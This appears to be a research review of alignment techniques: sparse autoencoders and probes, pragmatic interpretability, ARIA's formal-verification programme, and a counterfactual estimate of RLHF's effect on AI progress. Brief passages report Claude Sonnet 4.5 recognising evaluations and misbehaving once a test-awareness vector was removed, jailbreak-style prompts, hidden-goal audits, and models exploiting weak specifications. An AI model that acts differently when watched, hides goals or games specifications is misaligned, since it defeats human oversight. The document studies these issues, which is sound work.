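Sparse autoencoders draw on much older mathematics. Sparse coding describes each input as a combination of a few items from a dictionary, and dictionary learning finds the items that make up the dictionary. In 1993 Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published matching pursuit, a way of choosing the items for each input one at a time. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a sparse code learned from photographs of nature resembles how some cells in the brain's visual system respond.

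Sparse autoencoders were in use long before 2022. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports that Coates and Ng trained them on images in 2011 with the same penalty that Anthropic later used. Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule soon afterwards. Both projects found readable features such as edges. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from 2018 and 2021 of dictionary learning applied to language.

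Anthropic credited the research it drew on in neuroscience, statistics and machine learning. The program's own contribution was the theory of superposition, which gave a reason to expect a dictionary much larger than the layer to make a language model readable. Its researchers also did the engineering needed to try this on commercial models.

### Evidence against SAEs

#### Missing and misleading features

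The loss rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations from few features, not for finding the concepts a model uses. Nobody has a list of a real model's concepts to check against, so some researchers test SAEs on artificial data with known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports one such test, in which three out of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features but still accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right.

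The sparsity penalty can also distort features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for animals and another for rabbits. A text about a rabbit should activate both, but the SAE can reduce the penalty by building the animal direction into the rabbit feature and leaving the animal feature off. Researchers call this absorption. Someone who used the animal feature to find texts about animals would miss the ones about rabbits without any warning.

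Goodfire also found the opposite problem, where several features were active on similar inputs. The simple penalty is the same for two copies of a feature at half strength as for one at full strength. Turning up one copy was usually enough to encourage a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often required turning down several copies.

It is also unclear how much the features reflect the model and how much they depend on the SAE's training run. *Towards Monosemanticity* reported mostly similar features in different language models. But Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). Lamsiyah and colleagues report that when other researchers trained SAEs on models with randomised weights, which had learned nothing, the overall interpretability scores in several settings were similar to those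 for trained models. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own computations.

#### Simple probes did better

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues described a practical test of SAEs, in which they tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests with added text designed to get past its refusals. They expected that a probe using only a few SAE features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better on tricks that weren't in that data.

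Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on new tricks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

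The SAE did help in one way, as its features revealed that harmful and harmless prompts in the data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the linear probe, since the probe could otherwise have relied on them. The team still decided to give SAE research a lower priority. It thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, though it didn't consider them useless.

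Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary kinds of probe would improve results. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another. They chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average final score.

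The researchers then tried conditions in which readable features might help more. SAE probes brought no overall gain when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance when they were in another language. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

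SAEs have also worked less well than simpler ways of steering a model. In a 2025 evaluation, Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors tried to make models bring a chosen concept into their answers, and both prompting and fine-tuning worked better than SAEs. In a later test of controlling which language a model writes in, reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues, an ordinary steering vector scored 84.5 and the SAE version scored 42.3. They warn that the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

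### Known and unknown concepts

The main defence of SAEs is that these tests used them for the wrong task. Peng and colleagues, whose position paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, point out that the experimenters in each case already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control. An SAE is at a disadvantage in such cases because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, while a probe trained on labelled examples can use all the information in those activations. Unlike a probe, though, an SAE can supply a list of concepts that nobody has thought of.

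Jack Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic used a method closely related to the SAE to study how a model writes rhymes. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, a feature for "rabbit" was active, and the line ended with that word. The researchers didn't need to suspect beforehand that this feature would be there. The model had apparently planned the rhyme, and they confirmed this by changing the features.

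The other main example is hypothesis generation. Researchers train an SAE on numerical summaries of texts, pick out the features that best predict some outcome, and have a language model describe them. For news headlines, the outcome might be the number of clicks, and one hypothesis might be that headlines expressing surprise get more of them. People or another model can then label the headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis without the SAE. An unreliable feature therefore does less damage than in a detector, because the later test can catch it. In experiments, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

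The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains many of the results, and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, has reached a similar view. But its support is less independent than it looks, because the same five people wrote the position paper and developed the hypothesis method, which is one of the paper's two main examples. SAEs also may not be the only good tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in their datasets with simpler methods as well as with SAEs. When Anthropic had teams search for a hidden goal in a model, SAEs helped, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

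Nguyen and co-authors, however, found in 2025 that SAE features made better detectors of personal information than the alternatives, but not when the text was only in English. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may improve at acting on known concepts. They also acknowledge that there is less reason to invest in SAEs for someone who thinks the most important problems are of that kind, such as controlling a model's behaviour.

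### Where people use SAEs

SAEs meet the standard for use inside laboratories, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described applying them to their own models. They play a smaller role in safety audits than their fame suggests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used contrasting prompts to make a steering vector for being tested, a simple method that SAEs did not beat. When they subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

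Outside the companies, anyone can study SAEs without training one, because Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Llama models are free to download. The website Neuronpedia shows which features are active on a sentence and labels many of them. Smith and colleagues cite it to illustrate a weakness of SAEs, which is that the features active on an arbitrary sentence don't seem to match a clear explanation perfectly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a newer collection, Gemma Scope 2, and an open-source program for viewing features.

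In September 2024 Goodfire released a chat program that used SAEs to let people adjust the features of Llama 3, and it also offered programmers access to its SAEs. It had retired both products by February 2026, so they support a rating of "part of shipped products" only until then. The company has continued to use SAEs. For *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, it trained one on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. This required activations from one layer for 3 billion word fragments, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them would take about six hours on ten machines with eight graphics processors each. A company can afford this, but it is expensive for most university groups.

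The use of SAEs furthest from the original aim is studying text and the world. Researchers have used them to look for what predicts partisanship in speeches to the US Congress. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) places SAEs in a growing literature in economics and computer science on generating hypotheses from text and other raw data. Biologists have trained SAEs on protein models and found features that predict properties such as stability at high temperatures. In medicine, much of what Peng and colleagues describe is still only proposed, such as searching clinical notes for symptoms that predict how patients fare.

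Other projects compare the outputs of AI systems. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that Grok-4 ended its answers with a polite offer of further help about 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5 did. In data used for RLHF, Movva and co-authors found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject ones that stressed environmental sustainability. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAEs to recognise machine-written text.

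These projects meet the standard for use outside AI safety, although most are research papers rather than routine practice. They are also clearly by-products, because learning which headlines people click on doesn't require a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

### Methods that are replacing SAEs

An SAE shows which concepts are present at one point in a model but not how the model gets from one concept to the next. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict a component's output from its input, rather than to rebuild that input, again using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then trace how features at one stage contribute to features at a later one. Lindsey and co-authors used a version that spans several layers to study rhyming and addition. For 36 + 59, they found one feature for the units digit 5 and another for adding numbers near 40 and 50, which combined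 to give 95.

Other designs try to fix the SAE itself. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to keep broad concepts as well as narrow ones. Smith and colleagues thought these SAEs had made substantial progress on absorption. Some researchers no longer assume that a concept is a single direction, and look for curved surfaces or groups of directions instead.

Changing the design of SAEs may not fix their main weaknesses. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders and other related methods would transform the field soon, if ever. Peng and colleagues count most of these methods as SAEs in their argument and expect the best design to keep changing.

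### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Nanda announced that his team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its guiding aim. He says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs helped change his mind. His team spent most of 2024 on them, and for the first half of the year it tried to make them rebuild activations more accurately. He doesn't think he learned much from that work, because nobody knew what greater accuracy would make possible. He learned more once the team asked what SAEs could do that simpler methods couldn't.

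The team now starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping future models from recognising tests. It then looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that should show progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with a real task. Nanda's example to follow is the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which researchers used a subtraction to get a result that years of ambitious reverse-engineering had not produced.

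Some researchers objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work around its later uses. A two-week check might end such a project before it produced anything measurable. Nanda's team accepted that this could be true and disagreed internally about how much undirected research to support. The team wanted part of the field to keep doing it, but thought there was probably already too much because researchers found it so attractive.

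Success on a proxy task can also be misleading. A lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that hides its intentions. Nanda's team gives this example itself and recommends checking regularly whether a task still matches the goal behind it. Progress on current tasks also may not carry over if future AI differs too much from today's language models, although this would weaken most other experimental safety research too.

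The broadest criticism was that the change was part of a drift towards small improvements across AI safety research. The critic who made it feared that younger researchers would give up on solving alignment before they understood what that would involve. Others replied that they didn't expect anyone to solve alignment outright, and that modest measures could still greatly reduce the risk. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability had the opposite complaint, that the failure of full reverse-engineering had been foreseeable for years and the field had deferred too much to its founders. Nanda's team concedes that, strictly speaking, it has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but it doesn't rule out others succeeding with more time and investment.

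## Formal verification tools

Researchers can prove facts about what a neural network does without understanding how it works internally. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a system meets a precise specification, and the goal of the guaranteed safe AI program was to produce such proofs for powerful AI systems. ARIA, the British agency that has funded this work, has since shifted to applying the tools mainly to protecting software from attack. Other teams were already doing this with tools developed independently of alignment research, so the program is responsible for only a small part of the recent growth in AI-assisted verification.

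### Proving a few lines of code

Suppose an autopilot requests a bank angle, and a short function limits the angle to 60 degrees. Here is the function, with a proof about it, in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs:

```lean
def limit (angle : Int) : Int :=
  if angle > 60 then 60 else angle

theorem limit_safe (angle : Int) : limit angle ≤ 60 := by
  unfold limit
  split <;> omega
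```

The first two lines are the program, which returns 60 for any angle above 60 and otherwise returns the angle unchanged. The line beginning with "theorem" is the specification that the result is at most 60 for any whole-number input.

The last two lines give Lean the steps for proving this. "Unfold" replaces the function's name with its definition, "split" takes the two branches separately, and "omega" does the arithmetic. In one branch the result is 60, and in the other the angle was already 60 or less. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step, accepts the proof, which covers every angle, whereas a tester could try only some.

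The specification is wrong, though. Suppose the autopilot writes a bank to the left as a negative number. If it requests −90, the function returns −90 and puts the aircraft on its side. But −90 is less than 60, so the theorem is true and the proof is correct. The programmer should have written

$$-60 \le \text{limit}(\text{angle}) \le 60$$

Nobody can prove this about the original function, because −90 is a counterexample. The proof succeeds only after the programmer adds a line that changes any value below −60 to −60.

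A function that always returns 0 still satisfies the new specification, but an aircraft using it could never turn. The programmer can rule this out by also requiring the function to leave any angle between −60 and 60 unchanged. Even then, the function could return 60 degrees to the left for a request of 70 degrees to the right. People can find these gaps in the specification of a two-line function in a few minutes, but such gaps are much harder to find in the specification of an operating system.

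### World model, specification and verifier

An AI system's output can cause harm in the world, so the system's specification has to cover the effects of its output as well as the output itself. Guaranteed safe AI therefore uses a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, alongside the specification and the verifier. The verifier's proof holds only if the world model is accurate.

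Suppose a neural network controls the drain of a flood tank. In the world model, the water rises or falls by one centimetre every minute. The specification requires the chance of an overflow before the tank next runs dry to be below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the verifier has shown that, with the network in control, the chance of a rise in any minute is at most one third.

To get from that fact to the specification, the verifier needs a certificate, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easy to check. If the water is $d$ centimetres below the rim, one certificate is

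$$V(d) = 2^{-d}$$

$V$ is 1 at the rim and halves with each centimetre below it. A rise therefore doubles $V$ and a fall halves it, so its average value a minute later is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(2V) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\big(\tfrac{1}{2}V\big) = V$$

So on average, $V$ never goes up, however long the tank runs. If the water starts ten centimetres below the rim, $V$ starts at 1/1,024. At the rim, $V$ is 1. The chance of reaching the rim is at most 1/1,024, because if it were higher, those cases alone would push the average above its starting value. The system therefore meets the specification. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, and ARIA funds a University of Birmingham project on certificates of this kind, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

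Certificates for real systems are much harder to find. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan that ARIA's programme adopted in May 2026, Nora Ammann expects AI to search for them. Some certificates would be neural networks, trained because nobody could write them by hand. A small trusted program would check the certificates, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. In a storm, the water might be as likely to rise as to fall. $V$ would then grow by 25 percent a minute on average, and the guarantee would no longer apply to the real tank, even though the proof contains no mistake. Ammann proposes software to detect observations that don't fit the model, and a simpler backup controller that can take over.

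One number is enough to describe a tank, but a world model for an AI system that advises a government would have to describe how people and institutions respond to advice, and nobody knows how to write that down. ARIA originally planned to avoid this problem by giving guarantees for one application at a time, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application. This could reduce the danger from AI in general only if developers agreed to deploy every powerful system behind a gatekeeper.

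### ARIA's change of aim

ARIA has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. The agency published the original plan in February 2024, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024). The plan was to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers.

The programme had three parts. One would build the mathematical tools, another would apply them to real problems, and the third would develop the machine learning that the gatekeepers needed. ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning work.

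#### Why the machine learning track ended

ARIA cancelled the machine learning track in November 2025. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, as had METR's measurements. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive by default. When applications were about to close, he considered it more likely than not that he would choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and they then ended the track.

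ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems and moved the applications money towards cybersecurity. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available, and ARIA concluded that the rapid progress of AI had proved this assumption wrong.

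By May 2026 Ammann had replaced Dalrymple, who stayed as technical adviser. Her new plan moved the £18 million to the tools. She also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and gave this as her reason for concentrating on making society more resilient. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, and to help people oversee research done by AI systems. But a verified product protects only its users. Without an agreement on gatekeepers, it doesn't stop a developer from releasing an unverified AI system.

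Dalrymple also expected AI companies to train their models on the programme's tools. He argued that a proof checker is harder for a model to exploit than ordinary software tests, since a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the proof itself, but a model could still exploit a bad specification. For example, a function that always returns 0 satisfies the limit on bank angles. The training would also make the companies' models more capable, which some donors to alignment research would consider a drawback.

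#### The cybersecurity projects

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that AI has made attacks much cheaper. Its examples include a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, so ARIA thinks it could shift the advantage to the defender.

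The call allows for three to six building teams, at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the builders then review the results and choose a new target. ARIA wants the attackers because a specification may be incomplete or rest on assumptions that fail in use. The work does not cover phishing, badly configured systems, or attacks through suppliers. ARIA estimates that the kind of attack it hopes to stop accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

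These projects had no results by early October 2026. They were due to start on 1 September, so the first eight-week cycle would end in late October. ARIA had not yet announced the winning teams. According to a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a further round of applications was open until 31 October.

### What the programme has produced

Most of the output so far from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is mathematics. Its funded work includes 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. The theorists wanted a common language for describing very different systems, so that someone could combine a model of a power station with a model of its control software and still prove things about the whole.

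The theory work narrowed when the rest of the programme did. The mathematician John Baez, an outside observer, wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that ARIA had kept only a few teams on the main project and left the others free to work on what they liked. The remaining teams would write software for programming with category theory, develop a general theory of building systems from smaller parts, and construct some examples. Baez expected a 300-page account of the whole design by September 2026. He apologised in advance for any errors. ARIA's list of projects is consistent with his description, with at least seven of the 22 marked as closed by September 2026.

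ARIA also planned to spend £14.2 million on three to six teams that would build the software platform and its user interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. Existing proof software mostly suits one person working on text files. Ammann wants a database that many AI agents can work on in parallel and that can reject claims submitted without a proof. She compares the most ambitious version to the relational database, a 1970 idea that became the standard way to store business records. It is too early to tell whether anyone outside the programme will want it.

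CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is a shared online workspace for building formal models, and people can already use it. Ammann includes it in a reading list of works that motivate or extend the programme's thinking. Its inclusion doesn't establish that ARIA funded its development, and is no evidence that anyone uses it for real decisions. On the evidence, it belongs at the research level of adoption.

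The programme's best-documented contact with possible users is in pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built mathematical models of their processes, and began working with industrial partners on products. ARIA describes these products as under development, so they don't yet count as adoption.

### The Beneficial AI Foundation and curve25519-dalek

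The Beneficial AI Foundation works on the more immediate problem of verifying code that many people already run. Its target is curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library in the programming language Rust. The foundation is linked to the guaranteed safe AI program through the physicist Max Tegmark, who presents the foundation's work and, like Ammann, co-wrote the 2024 proposal.

Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, goes through a typical function. The library stores very large numbers in five pieces and does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number, $p$. If $p$ were 7, then 23 and 9 would be interchangeable, because both leave a remainder of 2. The function makes a large number smaller without changing its remainder. Its specification has three conditions, which must hold for every input:

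- The output leaves the same remainder as the input when divided by $p$.
- Each of the five pieces stays below a set limit.
- The output as a whole stays below a set limit.

The programmers wrote the function for speed, so it is hard to see from the code that it meets these conditions. In the foundation's work, people write the specifications and AI coding agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check that they are readable enough to maintain.

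The foundation is verifying the library in two ways. One uses Verus, which checks the Rust code against specifications written alongside it. The other uses Aeneas to translate the Rust code into Lean.

#### How much is finished

The public figures don't show what share of the library the Beneficial AI Foundation has verified. An undated example in its setup instructions shows a run of Verus with 313 verified items and no errors, but the total number of items is unknown. *Add spec-taxonomy.toml and standardize axiom justification types*, by the contributor astefano, counts 48 axioms in the Verus version. The checker accepts axioms without proof. Many are established mathematics, but a false one could invalidate every proof that uses it.

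For the Lean version, the Beneficial AI Foundation records separately whether a function has a formal specification and whether anyone has proved that the function meets it. A long list of specified functions could therefore contain few verified ones. The foundation has also built tools that show which functions depend on which others and list everything a proof assumes. These tools may be more useful to other projects than the proofs themselves, because dependencies and assumptions are hard to track in large verification efforts.

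The Beneficial AI Foundation points out that the messaging service Signal and the anonymity network Tor use curve25519-dalek. This shows that the foundation chose an important library to verify, but Signal and Tor would use the code whether or not anyone had verified it, so their use isn't evidence that they have adopted the foundation's proofs.

The foundation's next project, Signal Shot, is to verify Signal's messaging software as a whole. Teams are to prove separately that the protocols are secure and that the individual functions are correct, then connect the two sets of proofs. In April 2026 the foundation was still asking volunteers to fill in specifications and proofs for the functions. The company Runtime Verification announced in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that it planned to take part, which would bring in people from outside AI safety.

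### Verification that alignment research did not produce

Formal verification of important software is older than any of the ambitious alignment programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and co-authors published a proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). The proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The same year, Xavier Leroy described CompCert, a verified program for translating C code into machine instructions, which took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

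HACMS, a program of the American defense research agency DARPA, then had people try to break into verified software. It used seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and they withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple cited HACMS as evidence that the cybersecurity plan could work, so in this case formal verification influenced the alignment program rather than the other way around.

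Lean also came from outside alignment research. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and mathematicians adopted it to check their proofs. AI companies later used it to train models, rewarding proofs that Lean verified. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and DeepSeek's provers learned to write Lean proofs this way, and competition mathematics was a standard test.

#### Verified cryptography in products

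Most teams whose verified code is in ordinary use have no documented origins in an alignment program. In his 2025 talk *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan reported that Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal were already using his team's verified version of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Signal was therefore running verified cryptography before the foundation set out to verify the rest of its software.

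While verifying its own code, Bhargavan's team also found a flaw in some other versions of ML-KEM. These versions divided secret numbers, and the time a division took could reveal something about the secret. The team's checks prevent this in the Rust code, but Bhargavan warned that a compiler or processor can introduce new leaks afterwards.

Microsoft does similar work on SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces verified code for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, a standard way to produce digital fingerprints of files. The team uses Rust, Aeneas and Lean, as the foundation does, and has AI agents write some of the proofs.

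The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has paid for another such project. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating cryptographic code into Lean and giving the unproved statements to two commercial AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by either system can't make a false statement pass. The code confirms other computations, and according to Runtime Verification, the researchers' employer, a bug in a single step could silently invalidate all of those confirmations. The company therefore had a strong commercial reason to verify the code.

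### How much of the growth came from alignment programs

AI has made verification much less laborious since seL4. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and co-authors tested general-purpose language models on 12,504 specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. According to ARIA, the models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what models could do in late 2026.

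Alignment programs produced little of this growth. The proof checkers came from programming-language research, and the AI provers from companies that wanted models to be better at mathematics and code. Microsoft and the Ethereum Foundation wanted secure cryptography for their own reasons. Governments also fund related research that is not labelled as alignment. In February 2026 DARPA announced CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning for defence and commercial uses (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning track because the technology was arriving without ARIA's help.

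The guaranteed safe AI program can reasonably be credited with ARIA's theory projects and software platform, since the stated motive of ARIA's original plan was to make AI safe. The case is weaker for the foundation's work on curve25519-dalek and Signal, which shares people with the program but relies on tools from elsewhere. All of this was still research in October 2026, with no documented use in a shipped product. The program could deserve more credit if companies adopt components from the £20 million of security projects, or if AI developers start to train models with ARIA's tools.

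## Estimating whether the techniques would have arrived anyway

Dalrymple cancelled ARIA's machine learning track because he expected AI companies to produce most of what he had planned to fund. Judging an older program requires the same kind of estimate in hindsight. Even if a technique clearly came from a program, someone else might have invented it a few months later. The program would then deserve credit for making the technique available a few months sooner, but not for everything people have since done with it.

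### A procedure for estimating time gained

Time gained is how much earlier people could use a technique because the program existed. Estimating it takes five steps:

1. Choose a specific event and date it. "Learning from human feedback" is too vague, because simple systems did that by 2009. "Companies sell access to language models trained on human preferences" is specific enough, and it had happened by 2022.
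2. Imagine the world without the program's staff, papers and code, and without anyone who learned the technique from them. Leave the computers, the customers and the other researchers in place.
3. Estimate when someone in that world would have produced the technique.
4. Estimate when models became capable enough for the technique to work.
5. Give a range, because nobody can observe the world without the program.

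The third step depends mostly on earlier work, independent inventors and commercial demand. Earlier work shortens the time a technique would have taken to arrive, because a newcomer can start from a published method. It is weaker evidence that the technique would have arrived anyway if the method went unused for years, since whatever kept people from using it might have continued to.

Independent invention is the best evidence of when a technique would have arrived anyway, because it can be dated. If a group with no connection to the program published the same technique eight months later, the program probably brought it forward by about eight months. Adoption by hundreds of companies that read about a technique is not evidence that any of them would have invented it.

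Commercial demand gives companies a reason to look for a technique, though they may not recognise the need until a product succeeds.

The size of models matters because a technique can exist for years before any model is good enough to use it. Let $I$ be the date when the program produced the technique, $I'$ the date when someone else would have, and $M$ the date when models became capable enough. Then

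$$\text{time gained} = \max(I', M) - \max(I, M)$$

Suppose a program invents a technique in 2018 that others would have invented in 2022. If models could first use it in 2020, the program gained only two years. If they could first use it in 2024, the program gained nothing. The formula slightly undervalues early work, which can bring $M$ forward by solving engineering problems or training people. It also omits what the researchers would otherwise have done with their time.

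### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

RLHF is the best case for trying out the procedure, because one of its inventors, Christiano, argued about it in public with a well-informed critic. Christiano defended his work on RLHF in January 2023, and Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with alignment researchers, challenged him in the comments. Critics charged that RLHF had made AI systems more useful and profitable and so had brought dangerous ones closer, which would make RLHF's earlier arrival a harm.

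Christiano thought someone was bound to develop RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also thought it wasn't very important to AI companies' income at the time, because imitation (fine-tuning on examples of good answers) worked nearly as well. More generally, he expected safety researchers to account for little of the progress in AI capabilities, since they were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed up that progress.

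He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is a little over three days. He added that holding back RLHF would have delayed progress by less than it seemed, because people would have underestimated their models for longer and then caught up faster.

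Habryka replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He credited it with most of ChatGPT's success, and said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He also didn't accept that RLHF was inevitable, saying that no capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He discounted Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the interval at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

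He also accused RLHF's defenders of inconsistency, saying they had earlier told him their work was valuable partly because it might not otherwise happen. A program's defenders can't claim years of benefit to alignment research from RLHF while treating its commercial effects as inevitable, because if the program made RLHF arrive sooner, it brought both forward by the same amount of time.

Another commenter argued that the work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently, and that any harm from RLHF still had to be weighed against its benefits.

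### From $10 billion to weeks

Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, using a broad definition that included spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Ten billion dollars is 5 percent of the lower figure and 2 percent of the higher one. Once Christiano understood how broad the definition was, he said he would probably accept an increase of that size.

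The percentage depends heavily on the definition. Another commenter doubted that the major companies could use more than about $50 billion that year, and $10 billion would be 20 percent of that.

Christiano had first objected that if every important cause received this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He then pointed out that independent effects don't add up in that way. Suppose 100 unrelated causes can each raise or lower investment by $10 billion. Some push up and others push down, so the typical total swing is

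$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

or $100 billion, instead of $1,000 billion. ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect even if many other things had effects just as large.

Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. A simple model in which investment doubles every year gives a similar answer. An extra 2 percent puts investment about 10 days ahead of schedule, and an extra 5 percent about 26 days. Progress also depends on people and ideas, and extra money does less to increase those, so the effect on AI itself should be smaller.

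Christiano's estimate for the whole ChatGPT release, including effects other than investment, was 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka's was 8 to 16. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards powerful AI than most AI investment does, and guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

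#### RLHF's part in the release

These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, not for RLHF. OpenAI could have released a chatbot without RLHF, or used RLHF without releasing a free chatbot. Using these estimates to work out the effect of RLHF requires estimating how much smaller the effect of the release would have been with the next best training method.

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks of it. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained by imitating good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought it mattered more that ordinary users could easily try the model and talk to it directly, and that it surprised people who hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He didn't estimate RLHF's share, but if it was a tenth, his estimate for the release implies that RLHF brought powerful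 AI forward by about one to three days.

On these figures, the two men's estimates for RLHF differ by a factor of 20 to 40. Their disagreement about the release accounts for a factor of 4 to 8, and their disagreement about whether imitation could have replaced RLHF accounts for a factor of 5.

### Whether imitation could have replaced RLHF

OpenAI's work on summaries suggests that imitation was a noticeably worse method, because the RLHF model did better with human judges than an imitation model ten times larger.

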